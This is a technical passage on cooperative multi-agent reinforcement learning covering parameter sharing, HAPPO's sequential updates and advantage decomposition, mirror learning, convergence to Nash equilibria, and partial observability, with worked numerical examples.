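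The penalty game is degenerate because agents that avoid action 1 are indifferent between actions 2 and 3, so they can mix the two and still be at a local optimum.

To estimate how often symmetric optima are mixed, Emmons and colleagues generated test games with a suite of programs called GAMUT. They made 100 games of each size, with two to five agents and two to five actions. In the random games, payoffs were uniform between −100 and 100 and did not depend on which agent took which action. For each game they ran a numerical optimiser and a simulation of evolving strategies ten times each, and kept the best of the 20 results.

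The best symmetric policy found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on their size. It was never mixed in coordination games, where the best outcomes require everyone to choose the same action. In random games with two agents and two actions, the exact probability that the best symmetric policy is mixed is 1/3, compared with 36% in the experiment. This is because the policy is mixed when the payoff for choosing different actions is the largest of three independent draws.

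Instability can lower the return if agents adapt separately. A tiny bonus for going home would make both coin-tossing taxis prefer home, and if both switched at once, the return would fall from 1.5 to about 1. Emmons and colleagues applied the most harmful tiny payoff changes to the unstable random games and let all agents switch to their best responses simultaneously. The return fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game.

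### Giving each agent an identity

The usual remedy is to add the agent's identity to its input, as a list of $n$ numbers with a 1 in the agent's position and 0s elsewhere. The network then computes $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, i)$, and a large enough network can represent any combination of individual policies. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this input with a shared Q-network so that agents can develop different roles.

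Early in training, a network may treat the identities almost alike, so both taxis choose with probabilities near $\tfrac12$. With $p = \tfrac12 + x$ and $q = \tfrac12 + y$, the return is $1.5 - 2xy$. If each taxi takes small gradient steps on its own probability, the sum $x + y$ shrinks and the difference $x - y$ grows, so any initial difference widens until the taxis split up. In a grid game where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, Fu and colleagues found that a shared policy without identities scored −0.64. Adding identities or using separate networks achieved the optimum of −0.48.

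Once agents have identities, the theorem on symmetric optima no longer applies directly. The argument for separate policies applies instead if the network can adjust one agent's behaviour without changing the others', which may not be possible in real networks. Zhong and colleagues report that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with each other's learning. Sharing a policy only among similar agents helps in some tasks, but requires knowing in advance which agents are similar.

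Identity inputs also make it hard to add an agent after training, as Guo, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Scalable Collaboration*. Their method generates the parameters of one layer of the policy network for each agent, using that agent's observations and memory, and shares all the other layers between agents.

### Recent evidence on when to share

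Similarity between agents is the clearest guide to whether sharing a policy will help. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that sharing helped in a traffic task with interchangeable agents but was less effective where agents had specialised roles, as in controlling a robotic hand. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that exploration may also make sharing fail, and proposes sharing within smaller groups to test whether the coupling between agents is the cause.

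The effect of parameter sharing also depends on the learning rule. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports that HAPPO with shared parameters had the most variable results of all the methods compared, and that some runs on one StarCraft map did not converge. This is probably because HAPPO updates one agent at a time, while a change to a shared network alters every agent's policy at once.

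For teams of language models, *UnityMAS-O* (2026) lets developers assign all roles to one model, each group of roles to its own model, or every role to a separate one. When all roles share a model, the role prompt distinguishes them much as an identity input distinguishes agents. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one role to search for information and another to write answers. A shared policy did slightly better early in training, but separate policies did better by the end.

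*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) attributes the slow learning of shared policies partly to unequal weighting of the roles. Training averaged each output's loss over its own length, so the role that made the final decision, which wrote much shorter outputs than the others, dominated the shared gradient. In one voting task, weighting each role's loss by its average output length let the shared policy learn almost as fast as separate ones.

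## HAPPO: agents update one after another

HAPPO gives each agent its own policy and updates the agents one at a time. The following game shows why this can matter. Two agents each choose once between two actions, and the team receives:

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1: action 1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose both agents play action 0 with probability 0.7, for an expected return of 0.75. Each agent's best response is then action 1, which earns 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, while action 0 earns 0.6. If both switch at once, the team receives −1, the lowest payoff in the game. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2 gets 2 from action 0 and −1 from action 1, so it chooses action 0 and the team receives 2.

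Zhong and colleagues prove that simultaneous best responses lead to the worst outcome whenever both agents play action 0 with probability above 0.6. Kuba, Feng and colleagues call this the "trap of heterogeneity" in *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022), because it can happen to agents that have separate policies.

Large gradient steps cause the same problem. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, each agent picks a number and the reward is the product of the two. If the agents start at 1 and −1 and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 3, they move to −2 and 2, and the reward falls from −1 to −4. If agent 1 moves to −2 first, agent 2's gradient changes sign, so agent 2 moves to −7 and the reward rises to 14.

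### The advantage decomposition lemma

To update in sequence, an agent needs to know what its action is worth given what the earlier agents do. Number the agents in the order in which they update, and let $Q^{1:m}_\pi(s, a^{1:m})$ be the joint action value when the first $m$ agents take the actions $a^{1:m}$, averaged over what the later agents do. Agent $m$'s conditional advantage is

$$A^m_\pi(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m) = Q^{1:m}_\pi(s, a^{1:m}) - Q^{1:m-1}_\pi(s, a^{1:m-1}).$$

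The advantage decomposition lemma states that these terms add up to the joint advantage:

$$A_\pi(s, a) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m_\pi(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m).$$

In the proof, each $Q^{1:m}_\pi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the one for all agents, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, and the one for no agents, $V_\pi(s)$. This leaves $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, which is the joint advantage.

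In the two-action game, with both agents playing action 0 with probability 0.7, the lemma gives:

| Joint action (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1's term | Agent 2's term | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.75 |
| 0, 1 | −0.15 | +1.40 | +1.25 |
| 1, 0 | +0.35 | +0.90 | +1.25 |
| 1, 1 | +0.35 | −2.10 | −1.75 |

Without conditioning on agent 1's action, agent 2's advantage for action 1 is also +0.35. Adding the two advantages gives +0.70 for the joint action (1, 1), but its true advantage is −1.75.

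The lemma is an identity, so it holds in every cooperative Markov game. Unlike VDN and QMIX, it needs no assumption about how the joint value splits, because each agent's term can depend on the earlier agents' actions. However, agents cannot act on these terms independently, because they would have to see what the earlier agents chose. HAPPO therefore uses the lemma only during training.

The order affects each agent's share but not the total. For the joint action (1, 0), if agent 1 comes first, its share is 0.35 and agent 2's is 0.90. If agent 2 comes first, its share is −0.15 and agent 1's is 1.40.

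### From a lower bound to HATRPO

HAPPO's guarantees go back to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the single-agent method that preceded PPO. Its theory gives a lower bound on the return of a new policy $\bar\pi$:

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right] - C\, D(\pi, \bar\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a} |A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

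Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s$ under the old policy, and $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies over all states. The KL divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a) \log\big(\pi(a)/\bar\pi(a)\big)$, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The sum estimates the gain as if the new policy visited the same states as the old one, and the penalty bounds the error in that estimate.

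Zhong and colleagues extend the bound to teams. Since the agents act independently, the KL divergence between two joint policies in a state is the sum of the agents' own divergences. The lemma splits the advantage in the same way, so

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^n \Big[ L^m_\pi(\bar\pi^{1:m-1}, \bar\pi^m) - C\, D(\pi^m, \bar\pi^m) \Big].$$

$L^m_\pi$ is agent $m$'s expected conditional advantage, weighted by state visits, when the earlier agents already follow their new policies. If an agent keeps its old policy, its bracket is exactly 0, whatever the earlier agents have done. So if each agent in turn maximises its own bracket, no bracket is negative and the return cannot fall (their Theorem 7).

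In a one-shot game $\gamma$ is 0, so $C$ is 0 and each agent plays a best response to its teammates' latest policies. In longer games the penalty makes the steps tiny. For example, if both warehouse robots lift with probability 1/2, $C$ is 400, and the first robot to update raises its probability of lifting only to about 0.505.

HATRPO, the heterogeneous-agent version of TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence. Each agent computes an update direction from the gradient of its objective and the second derivatives of the KL divergence. It then shortens the step until the objective improves on the sampled data.

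### HAPPO's clipped objective

HAPPO avoids the second derivatives by using PPO's clipping. Agent $m$ maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho^m M^m,\ \text{clip}(\rho^m, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, M^m\big), \qquad M^m = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m-1} \frac{\bar\pi^j(a^j \mid s)}{\pi^j(a^j \mid s)}\right) \hat A(s,a),$$

where $\rho^m$ is the agent's own probability ratio and $\hat A$ is the estimated joint advantage. The batch comes from the old policies, in which the earlier agents' new favourite actions are too rare. Multiplying by the earlier agents' ratios corrects for this, so with accurate advantages the average is right for the policies those agents now follow. One estimate of the joint advantage is enough for all agents.

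HAPPO collects data, estimates $\hat A$ and trains its critic much as MAPPO does. The policy updates run as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random order of the agents and sets $M = \hat A$.
2. The next agent in the order takes several gradient steps on its clipped objective.
3. The algorithm multiplies $M$ by that agent's new probability ratio and returns to step 2 until every agent has updated.

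In the two-action game, take $\epsilon = 0.2$, accurate averages and agent 1 first. Agent 1's objective is highest when it raises its probability of action 1 from 0.3 to 0.36. Its ratio is then 1.2 for action 1 and 0.64/0.7 = 0.914 for action 0, and agent 2 works with these numbers:

| Joint action | Joint advantage | Agent 1's ratio | $M$ for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.75 | 0.914 | −0.69 |
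| 0, 1 | +1.25 | 0.914 | +1.14 |
| 1, 0 | +1.25 | 1.2 | +1.50 |
| 1, 1 | −1.75 | 1.2 | −2.10 |

For agent 2, action 1's lead over action 0 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. The lead is still positive, so agent 2 also raises its probability of action 1 to 0.36, as it would in a simultaneous update. The methods first differ in the second round, when agent 1 raises its probability to 0.432. Action 0 is then better for agent 2 by 0.16, so agent 2 lowers its probability of action 1. The table shows the probability of action 1 if agent 1 always updates first.

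| Round | HAPPO: agent 1 | HAPPO: agent 2 | Return | Simultaneous: both agents | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.792 | 0.360 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.288 | 0.818 | 0.432 | 0.795 |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.230 | 0.900 | 0.346 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.622 | 0.184 | 1.039 | 0.415 | 0.799 |

HAPPO's agents take on different roles and approach a return of 2. Simultaneous updates keep the agents identical, so they hover around the mixed equilibrium, where each plays action 1 with probability 0.4 and the return is 0.8. With sampled data, noise would eventually make their policies differ.

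Updating in sequence adds little to training time. In a six-agent robot task, Zhong and colleagues measured 25 seconds of policy updates per million steps for HAPPO and 12 for MAPPO with a shared network, out of roughly 400 seconds in total.

### Why only equilibria remain

Zhong and colleagues derive HATRPO and HAPPO from a penalised algorithm. Their Theorem 8 states that if every update order has a positive probability, the joint policies this algorithm produces have at least one limit point, and every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. A limit point is a joint policy that the sequence approaches again and again. The theorem does not establish whether the policies converge to a single one.

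The proof has three steps.

**The return converges** because it never falls and bounded rewards keep it below a fixed value. Action probabilities also lie in a bounded set, so the sequence of policies has limit points.

**No agent has a penalised gain left.** Suppose that at a limit point some agent could still make its bracket equal to $g > 0$. The sequence comes close to this point infinitely often. Each time, the agent has a fixed positive probability of updating first, and when it does, the return rises by almost $g$. The return would therefore grow without bound, which is impossible. The argument uses only the updates where this agent goes first, because its teammates have not changed their policies yet, so it faces exactly the policies at the limit point.

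**No agent can gain by changing its policy alone.** An agent's expected advantage in a state is linear in its own action probabilities. If other probabilities were better, a small move towards them would bring a gain proportional to its size, while the KL penalty would grow with the square of its size. For a small enough move, the gain would exceed the penalty and the bracket would be positive, which contradicts the previous step. Every agent therefore plays its best available actions in every state, and by the one-step test for a Nash equilibrium its policy is a full best response.

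The third step fails for actions with probability 0, because the penalty is not flat there. If a robot that always waits shifts a small share $t$ of its probability to lifting, the KL divergence is $-\log(1-t)$, which is about $t$ rather than a multiple of $t^2$. Suppose robot 1 always lifts and robot 2 always waits. The return is −5, and robot 2 could raise it to 10 by lifting. Shifting $t$ adds 5 × 15$t$ = 75$t$ to robot 2's bracket, but $C$ is 1,200, so the penalty is at least 1,200$t$. Neither robot changes its policy, so the algorithm never leaves this joint policy, although it is not an equilibrium.

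For any $\gamma$ above 1/5, the penalised algorithm never leaves a deterministic joint policy, so the theorem needs the extra condition that every action starts with a positive probability. Even with that condition, the proof would not cover limit points where an action's probability has shrunk to 0, which include all deterministic equilibria.

Updating agents in random order may matter less than the proof suggests. Zhong and colleagues found that a fixed order gave worse final results when two or six agents controlled a walking robot, but *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* reports little difference between fixed and random order on the six-agent walker and a 17-agent humanoid.

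### Mirror learning

Theorem 8 covers the penalised algorithm, which HAPPO only approximates. Kuba and colleagues point out that this is a weak justification for HAPPO, since PPO's clipping does not strictly limit how far a policy moves. They propose a broader framework, heterogeneous-agent mirror learning, which Zhong and colleagues develop further. In this framework, the agents still update in random order. Each chooses the policy that maximises its expected conditional advantage minus a drift, from a set of allowed policies called the neighbourhood.

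- The drift is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. It is never negative, and at the old policy it is 0 and flat.
- The neighbourhood must contain every policy within some small distance of the old one.
- The states used for averaging must all have positive probability, and these probabilities must change continuously with the joint policy.

Theorem 14 states that under every such method, the return never falls and converges to that of a Nash equilibrium, the values of all states converge to those of an equilibrium, and every limit point of the joint policies is an equilibrium.

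The proof of improvement does not require small policy updates. If each agent's expected conditional advantage is at least 0 in every state, the lemma implies that the team's expected joint advantage is too. Following the new joint policy for one time step and the old one afterwards is then at least as good as following the old one throughout. Repeating the argument for each later time step shows that the new joint policy is at least as good as the old one from every state.

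With exact advantages, the penalty that limited the robot's step to 0.005 is therefore unnecessary. If both robots lift with probability 1/2, robot 1 should choose to lift, because lifting gives an expected team reward of 6.5 and waiting gives 3.5. Once robot 1 lifts, the team receives 10 if robot 2 also lifts and 3 if it waits, so robot 2 should lift too. One round of updates without the penalty raises the team's expected reward from 5 to the optimum of 10.

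HATRPO fits the framework with a drift of 0 and the KL limit as its neighbourhood. For HAPPO, rewrite the clipped objective as

$$\min\big(\rho M,\ \text{clip}(\rho)M\big) = \rho M - \max\big(0,\ (\rho - \text{clip}(\rho))\,M\big).$$

The subtracted term is never negative, and it is 0 as long as the ratio stays inside the clipping range, so it qualifies as a drift. HAPPO therefore maximises the plain linear objective near the old policy, and an agent that cannot improve locally is already playing a best response. This again requires the old policy to give every action a positive probability, because an action with probability 0 never appears in its samples. Networks with a softmax output meet this condition.

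### Some equilibrium, not the best one

Neither theorem determines which equilibrium the team reaches. In the penalty game, the return is 8 if both agents play action 1, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. If both agents start by playing each of the three actions with probability 1/3, the expected return is −4.44. With exact best responses, the first agent drops action 1, which raises the return to −4, and then the second does the same, which raises it to 0. Every step improves the return, and after one round the team is at an equilibrium that it never leaves.

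The update order can decide the outcome. Suppose agent 1 plays action 1 with probability 1/2 and agent 2 plays it with probability 1/4. If agent 1 updates first, agent 2's probability is below the threshold of 3/8, so agent 1 stops playing action 1. Agent 2 then does the same, and the return is 0. If agent 2 updates first, agent 1's probability is above the threshold, so agent 2 switches permanently to action 1. Agent 1 then does the same, and the return is 8. If the order is random, each result has probability 1/2, and both are consistent with the theorems.

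Clipping makes the steps smaller but does not change their direction. The first HAPPO round from uniform play, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and accurate averages, lowers both agents' probabilities of action 1 exactly as MAPPO does. HAPPO prevents agents from undoing each other's improvements, but in the penalty game each agent's improvement, taken alone, leads away from the optimum.

### What changes with neural networks

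The deep-learning version of HAPPO breaks most of the premises behind these results.

| Premise | Why the proofs use it | HAPPO in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages for all joint actions | An estimated gain is a real gain | Estimates from a critic and sampled episodes |
| A separate table entry for every state, and full observation | An agent can improve in one state without changing its behaviour elsewhere | Neural networks, often with partial observations |
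| Exact maximisation by each agent | No agent leaves an available gain unused | A few gradient steps |
| Random update order | Every agent sometimes goes first | Met |
| Every state sampled | No state escapes the check for better actions | Depends on the game and on exploration |
| Separate policies | Later updates leave earlier agents' policies alone | Met unless agents share a network |

Theorem 14 therefore does not show that a trained HAPPO team is at a Nash equilibrium, or even that its return rises in every round. The sampled advantages also cause a problem specific to sequential updates.

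### The growing variance of M

The factor $M$ for the last of $n$ agents is a product of $n - 1$ probability ratios. If 16 earlier agents have each raised the probability of their sampled action by 20%, the product is about 18, so the sample counts about 18 times as much as it did for the first agent.

Le and Ta prove that the growth can be exponential. In their example, an even number of agents choose between two actions, and the team receives 1 if at least half choose action 1 and −1 otherwise. The agents start by choosing at random and estimate their objectives from samples. After one sequential update, the expected product of ratios for agent $m$, averaged over the new policies, is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, which exceeds 1,100 for the last of 20 agents. The product grows because all agents learn from the same advantage estimate, so their ratios tend to rise on the same samples.

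They also measured the variance of $M$ while HAPPO learned to control simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. The training code rescales the advantages so that the variance is 1 for the first agent. For the last agent to update, it reached about 10 on a six-agent walker, about 100 on an eight-agent ant and more than a million on a 17-agent humanoid. If clipping had kept all 16 earlier ratios on the humanoid below 1.2, the variance could have grown at most 342-fold, so some ratios must have gone far above 1.2. The random order spreads this noise across the agents, since each is sometimes last.

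Clip-HAPPO limits the variance of $M$ by replacing the product of the earlier agents' ratios with 1 whenever the product exceeds 1. The variance then cannot exceed the square of the largest advantage, however many agents there are. In the experiments, the variance stayed around 1.

Clip-HAPPO biases later agents' updates, because they account for a teammate playing an action less often but not more often. In the second round of the two-action game, agent 1 raises its probability of action 1 to 0.432. Agent 2 should then turn back, because action 0 is better by 0.16, but under clip-HAPPO action 1 appears better by 0.056. Agent 2 therefore moves the wrong way, and the agents do not take on different roles until the third round.

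Le and Ta state that a tabular version with a KL penalty, started from uniformly random policies, returns an ε-Nash equilibrium after $K$ rounds, with ε of order

$$\frac{\bar\epsilon\,\sqrt{n \log k}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the largest possible advantage and $k$ is the number of actions per agent. To halve ε, the team needs four times as many rounds.

The argument for this rate has a weak step. It bounds the gain from a fixed deviation in each state, averaged over all rounds, and then applies the same bound to an average weighted by how often the team visits each state. Those weights change between rounds as the teammates learn, so rounds with positive gains can count for more than rounds with negative ones. The step is sound in a game with a single state. Even there, a small average gain for one fixed deviation does not by itself establish an ε-Nash equilibrium,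 which requires that no deviation gains more than ε against the particular joint policy returned.

The experiments support the method more directly. Le and Ta report that clip-HAPPO did best overall on nine simulated robot tasks and had the highest win rate on two of three very hard StarCraft maps. The differences were negligible in tasks with at most three agents, which fits the explanation. When they halved the number of parallel simulations, so that each update used fewer samples, clip-HAPPO beat HAPPO in five of six tasks, and with a quarter of the simulations it beat HAPPO in four. Many of these comparisons rest on as few as three runs. Le and Ta also note that high variance does not always harm learning and may help exploration.

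### Agent-by-agent policy iteration

Sequential improvement is older than HAPPO. In 2019, Dimitri Bertsekas studied a version that first computes the exact value of the current joint policy. Then, in every state, the agents take turns picking the action with the highest value, given the new choices of the agents before them and the old choices of those after them. The number of comparisons therefore grows only linearly with the number of agents.

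This is mirror learning with no drift and no limit on the step. Suppose the policies are deterministic and agents change an action only for a strict gain. Each round then either raises the value of some state or changes nothing. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies and none can recur once replaced, so the process must stop at one where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The argument holds even if agents update in a fixed order. Zhong and colleagues note that Bertsekas's formulation adds artificial intermediate states in which some agents have already chosen their actions, while their own lemma applies to the original game.

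*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) uses alternating best responses when a coordinator directs many identical agents but can observe only $k$ of them at a time. The coordinator learns an approximate best response to the policy that the other agents share, then those agents learn an approximate best response to the coordinator's policy, and the two steps repeat. Anand and Karmarkar prove that this reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithmic factors. Longer training alone does not remove this error, because it depends on how many agents the coordinator observes.

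### K-level policy gradients

Agents can also take account of each other's changes while still updating at the same time. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first compute an ordinary simultaneous step for every agent. They then return to the starting parameters and compute each agent's step again, this time against the teammates' updated policies. Repeating this $K$ times gives

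$$\theta_i^{(k)} = \theta_i + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_i} J\big(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for agent $i$'s starting parameters, $\theta_{-i}$ for its teammates' and $\eta$ for the step size. With $K = 1$ this is the usual simultaneous update. As $K$ grows, the steps settle on a point where every agent responds exactly to its teammates' final policies, provided that $\eta < 1/(L(n-1))$. The constant $L$ limits how fast one agent's gradient changes with its teammates' parameters.

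In the two-action game, $L$ is 5, so the step size must be below 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, any difference between the agents near the mixed equilibrium grows per update by a factor of 1.5 for $K = 1$ and 1.75 for $K = 2$, approaching 2 as $K$ increases. Agents therefore leave this poor equilibrium faster at higher levels. But if their policies start identical, they stay identical at every level, whereas sequential updates separate them.

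The condition on the step size excludes the large steps that cause the worst conflicts. In the penalty game, $L$ is 32. If agent 1 starts by playing action 1 with probability 1/2 and agent 2 with probability 1/4, a simultaneous step of size 1/8 lowers the return from −5 to −9. With $K = 2$, each agent responds to a teammate that is about to reverse direction, so agent 1 ends up always playing action 1 and agent 2 never playing it, for a return of −12. If the agents instead update one after the other with the same step size, starting with agent 1, both stop playing action 1 and the return rises to 0.

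Reddi and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a "local Nash equilibrium" if they start close enough to one and the step size and second derivatives meet further conditions. By this term they mean a point where no agent can improve by following its own gradient, which in general is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium.

In the paper's tests on 11 maps of a fast StarCraft-like simulator, MAPPO with $K = 2$ matched or beat the other methods on nine. Raising $K$ further added little, and computing time grew roughly in proportion to $K$. Each agent's estimate contains the ratios of all its teammates, so the variance problem could arise here too, although the method clips the whole product. The tests did not include HAPPO, so they don't show whether anticipating teammates' changes works better than updating in sequence.

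## Which deviations count: memory, partial observation and neural networks

MAPPO updates all agents at once from a shared advantage, while HAPPO updates them one after another. In the convergence results for both, a deviating agent can choose any policy based on the full state. A trained agent usually sees only part of the state, may have no memory, and can only follow policies that its network can represent. A joint policy can therefore be an equilibrium among memoryless policies, or among the policies one network can represent, even though an agent could do better with more memory or a different network.

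### Games with partial observation

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds to the cooperative Markov game a set of possible observations for each agent and the probabilities $O(o^1, \dots, o^n \mid a, s')$ of what the agents observe when joint action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Each agent's policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)$ depends on its own history $h^i$ instead of the state. As *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, the cooperative Markov game is the special case in which every agent's observation reveals the state.

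With two possible observations per step, an agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 observation histories in five steps. If it has two actions, there are $2^{62}$ deterministic policies, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, and only four of them depend on the current observation alone.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, asked how hard it is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given return when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

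| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observation (a POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with partial observation | NEXP-complete |

NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve its hardest problems, and the best algorithms probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable.

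The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents each learn a random position on a grid, bit by bit, and must then choose a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They lose 1 if their tiles could not both belong to a valid tiling. They can avoid every loss only if their policies encode a valid tiling of the whole grid. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells takes 40 steps to describe, but each policy has to assign tiles to more than a million cells. Some special cases are easier. For example, the problem is NP-complete when the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent affects another's transitions or observations, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011).

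Partial observation also makes it harder to check for a Nash equilibrium. An agent whose teammates' policies are fixed faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes whatever the teammates remember. Finding a best response can therefore be PSPACE-hard.

### An equilibrium until one robot remembers

Suppose a lamp shows the two warehouse robots whether the shelf is free (green) or bolted to the floor (red), each with probability 1/2. The lamp then goes dark, and each robot lifts or waits once. If both lift, the shared reward is 10 when the shelf is free and −6 when it is bolted. If only one lifts, the reward is −1, and if both wait, it is 0.

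| Robot 1 | Robot 2 always lifts | Robot 2 lifts only after green |
|---|---|---|
| Always lifts | 2 | 4.5 |
| Always waits | −1 | −0.5 |
| Lifts only after green | 4.5 | 5 |

Memoryless robots see only a dark lamp when they act. If they lift with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the return is $4pq - p - q$. The best memoryless joint policy is for both to always lift, which has a return of 2 and is a strict equilibrium among memoryless policies. It is not a full Nash equilibrium, because the return rises to 4.5 if robot 1 remembers the colour and waits after red. Always waiting has a return of only 0, but it is a full Nash equilibrium because a lone lift reduces the return by 1 whatever the colour was.

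Published definitions differ on this point. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) defines a best response as a function of the current observation, so under this definition always lifting is a Nash equilibrium. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* limits each agent to a few memory states and improves their policies by repeated best responses. The method converges to a local optimum in polynomial time, but the best policy may need more memory.

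In HAPPO's original proof, Kuba and colleagues restrict the policies differently, assuming that each gives every action at least a small probability $\eta$. This avoids the problem with actions of probability 0, but the equilibrium holds only against deviations to other such policies. In the penalty game with $\eta = 0.01$, each agent can play action 1 with probability at most 0.98. If both play it with probability 0.98, either could gain 0.39 by always playing it.

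### Where gradient steps stop

A network can restrict an agent even when the agent sees everything. Suppose a robot drives through two junctions to reach a teammate whose policy is fixed. Its network has a single parameter $p$, the probability of turning left, which applies at both junctions. The team receives 10 if the robot turns left twice, 2 if it turns right twice, 12 for left then right, and −16 for right then left. The return is

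$$J(p) = 10p^2 + (12 - 16)\,p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2 = 16p^2 - 8p + 2.$$

If the robot always turns right, it earns 2, and a small increase in $p$ lowers the return. The return falls to 1 at $p = 1/4$ and gets back to 2 only at $p = 1/2$. Gradient steps therefore keep the robot turning right, although always turning left would earn 10. A network that could distinguish the junctions would earn 12.

| Robot's policy | Return | Stationary point | Equilibrium within the class | Full equilibrium |
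|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Always left | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Left, then right | 12 | outside the class | outside the class | yes |

A stationary point rules out only first-order gains from small parameter changes. In an equilibrium within the class, no agent can gain by switching to any other policy that its network can represent. In a full equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to any other policy, including one that uses its whole history. If the agents have separate networks, a full equilibrium that those networks can represent is also an equilibrium within the class, and every equilibrium within the class is a stationary point. The table shows that neither statement holds in reverse.

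*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves a similar result for common-payoff games with partial observation. Every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient methods, but some local optima are not Nash equilibria.

### What survives of the convergence proofs

Leonardos and colleagues assume full observation in their results on potential games, and the argument that QMIX settles only on equilibria when exploration is rare depends on the same assumption. Zhong and colleagues also assume it in HAPPO's proofs, because Dec-POMDPs are so hard to solve. In most of their experiments, however, agents act on partial observations. HAPPO used recurrent networks, which have memory, on seven of ten StarCraft maps and memoryless networks on the other three. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) note in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that the simulated robot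 tasks were an exception, because Zhong and colleagues used fully observable versions of them.

Part of the theory still holds if the state is redefined to include every agent's history. A policy based on local observations is then a policy on this larger state that ignores most of it. HAPPO's lower bound therefore applies, and the return never falls under the exact penalised algorithm, however little the agents remember.

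The equilibrium result needs further assumptions. Suppose that episodes have a fixed maximum length, each agent's policy has a separate table entry for every history of its observations and actions, and every history occurs. If its teammates' policies are fixed, an agent then faces an ordinary decision problem whose states are its own histories. The one-step test applies again, so a stationary point is a full Nash equilibrium. But with two possible observations per step, a table for 20 steps needs over two million entries, even ignoring the agent's own actions. With memoryless policies or ordinary neural networks, the guarantee covers only stationary points.

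Mirror learning's guarantee for large steps does not carry over to agents that cannot tell some states apart. It requires an expected advantage of at least 0 in every state, which such an agent may achieve only on average. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish the two junctions and earns 1 for turning left at one and right at the other, and 0 otherwise. If it turns left with probability 0.4, it earns 0.48 on average, and turning left has a positive average advantage. An update without a penalty or limit then makes it always turn left, which earns 0.

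The critic can also be biased if it sees the state but not the agents' histories, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) warns. Suppose a robot must spend a step looking at the lamp. Looking changes the robot's memory but not the state, so a state-only critic gives the next state the same value whether or not the robot looked. A one-step advantage then gives no credit for looking. A critic that takes both the state and the history as input avoids this bias. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that state-only critics can add both bias and variance, and explains that researchers often overlook this because learning from long histories is itself difficult.

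In *High Entropy Leads to Symmetry Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that in every Dec-POMDP, with a large enough entropy bonus, tabular policies that follow the exact gradient converge to the same joint policy from any starting point. This joint policy is a stationary point of the return plus the bonus, so it need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the penalty game with a bonus weight of 20, both agents learn to play action 1 with probability 0.31, and either could gain 0.64 by never playing it.

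### Testing a trained team

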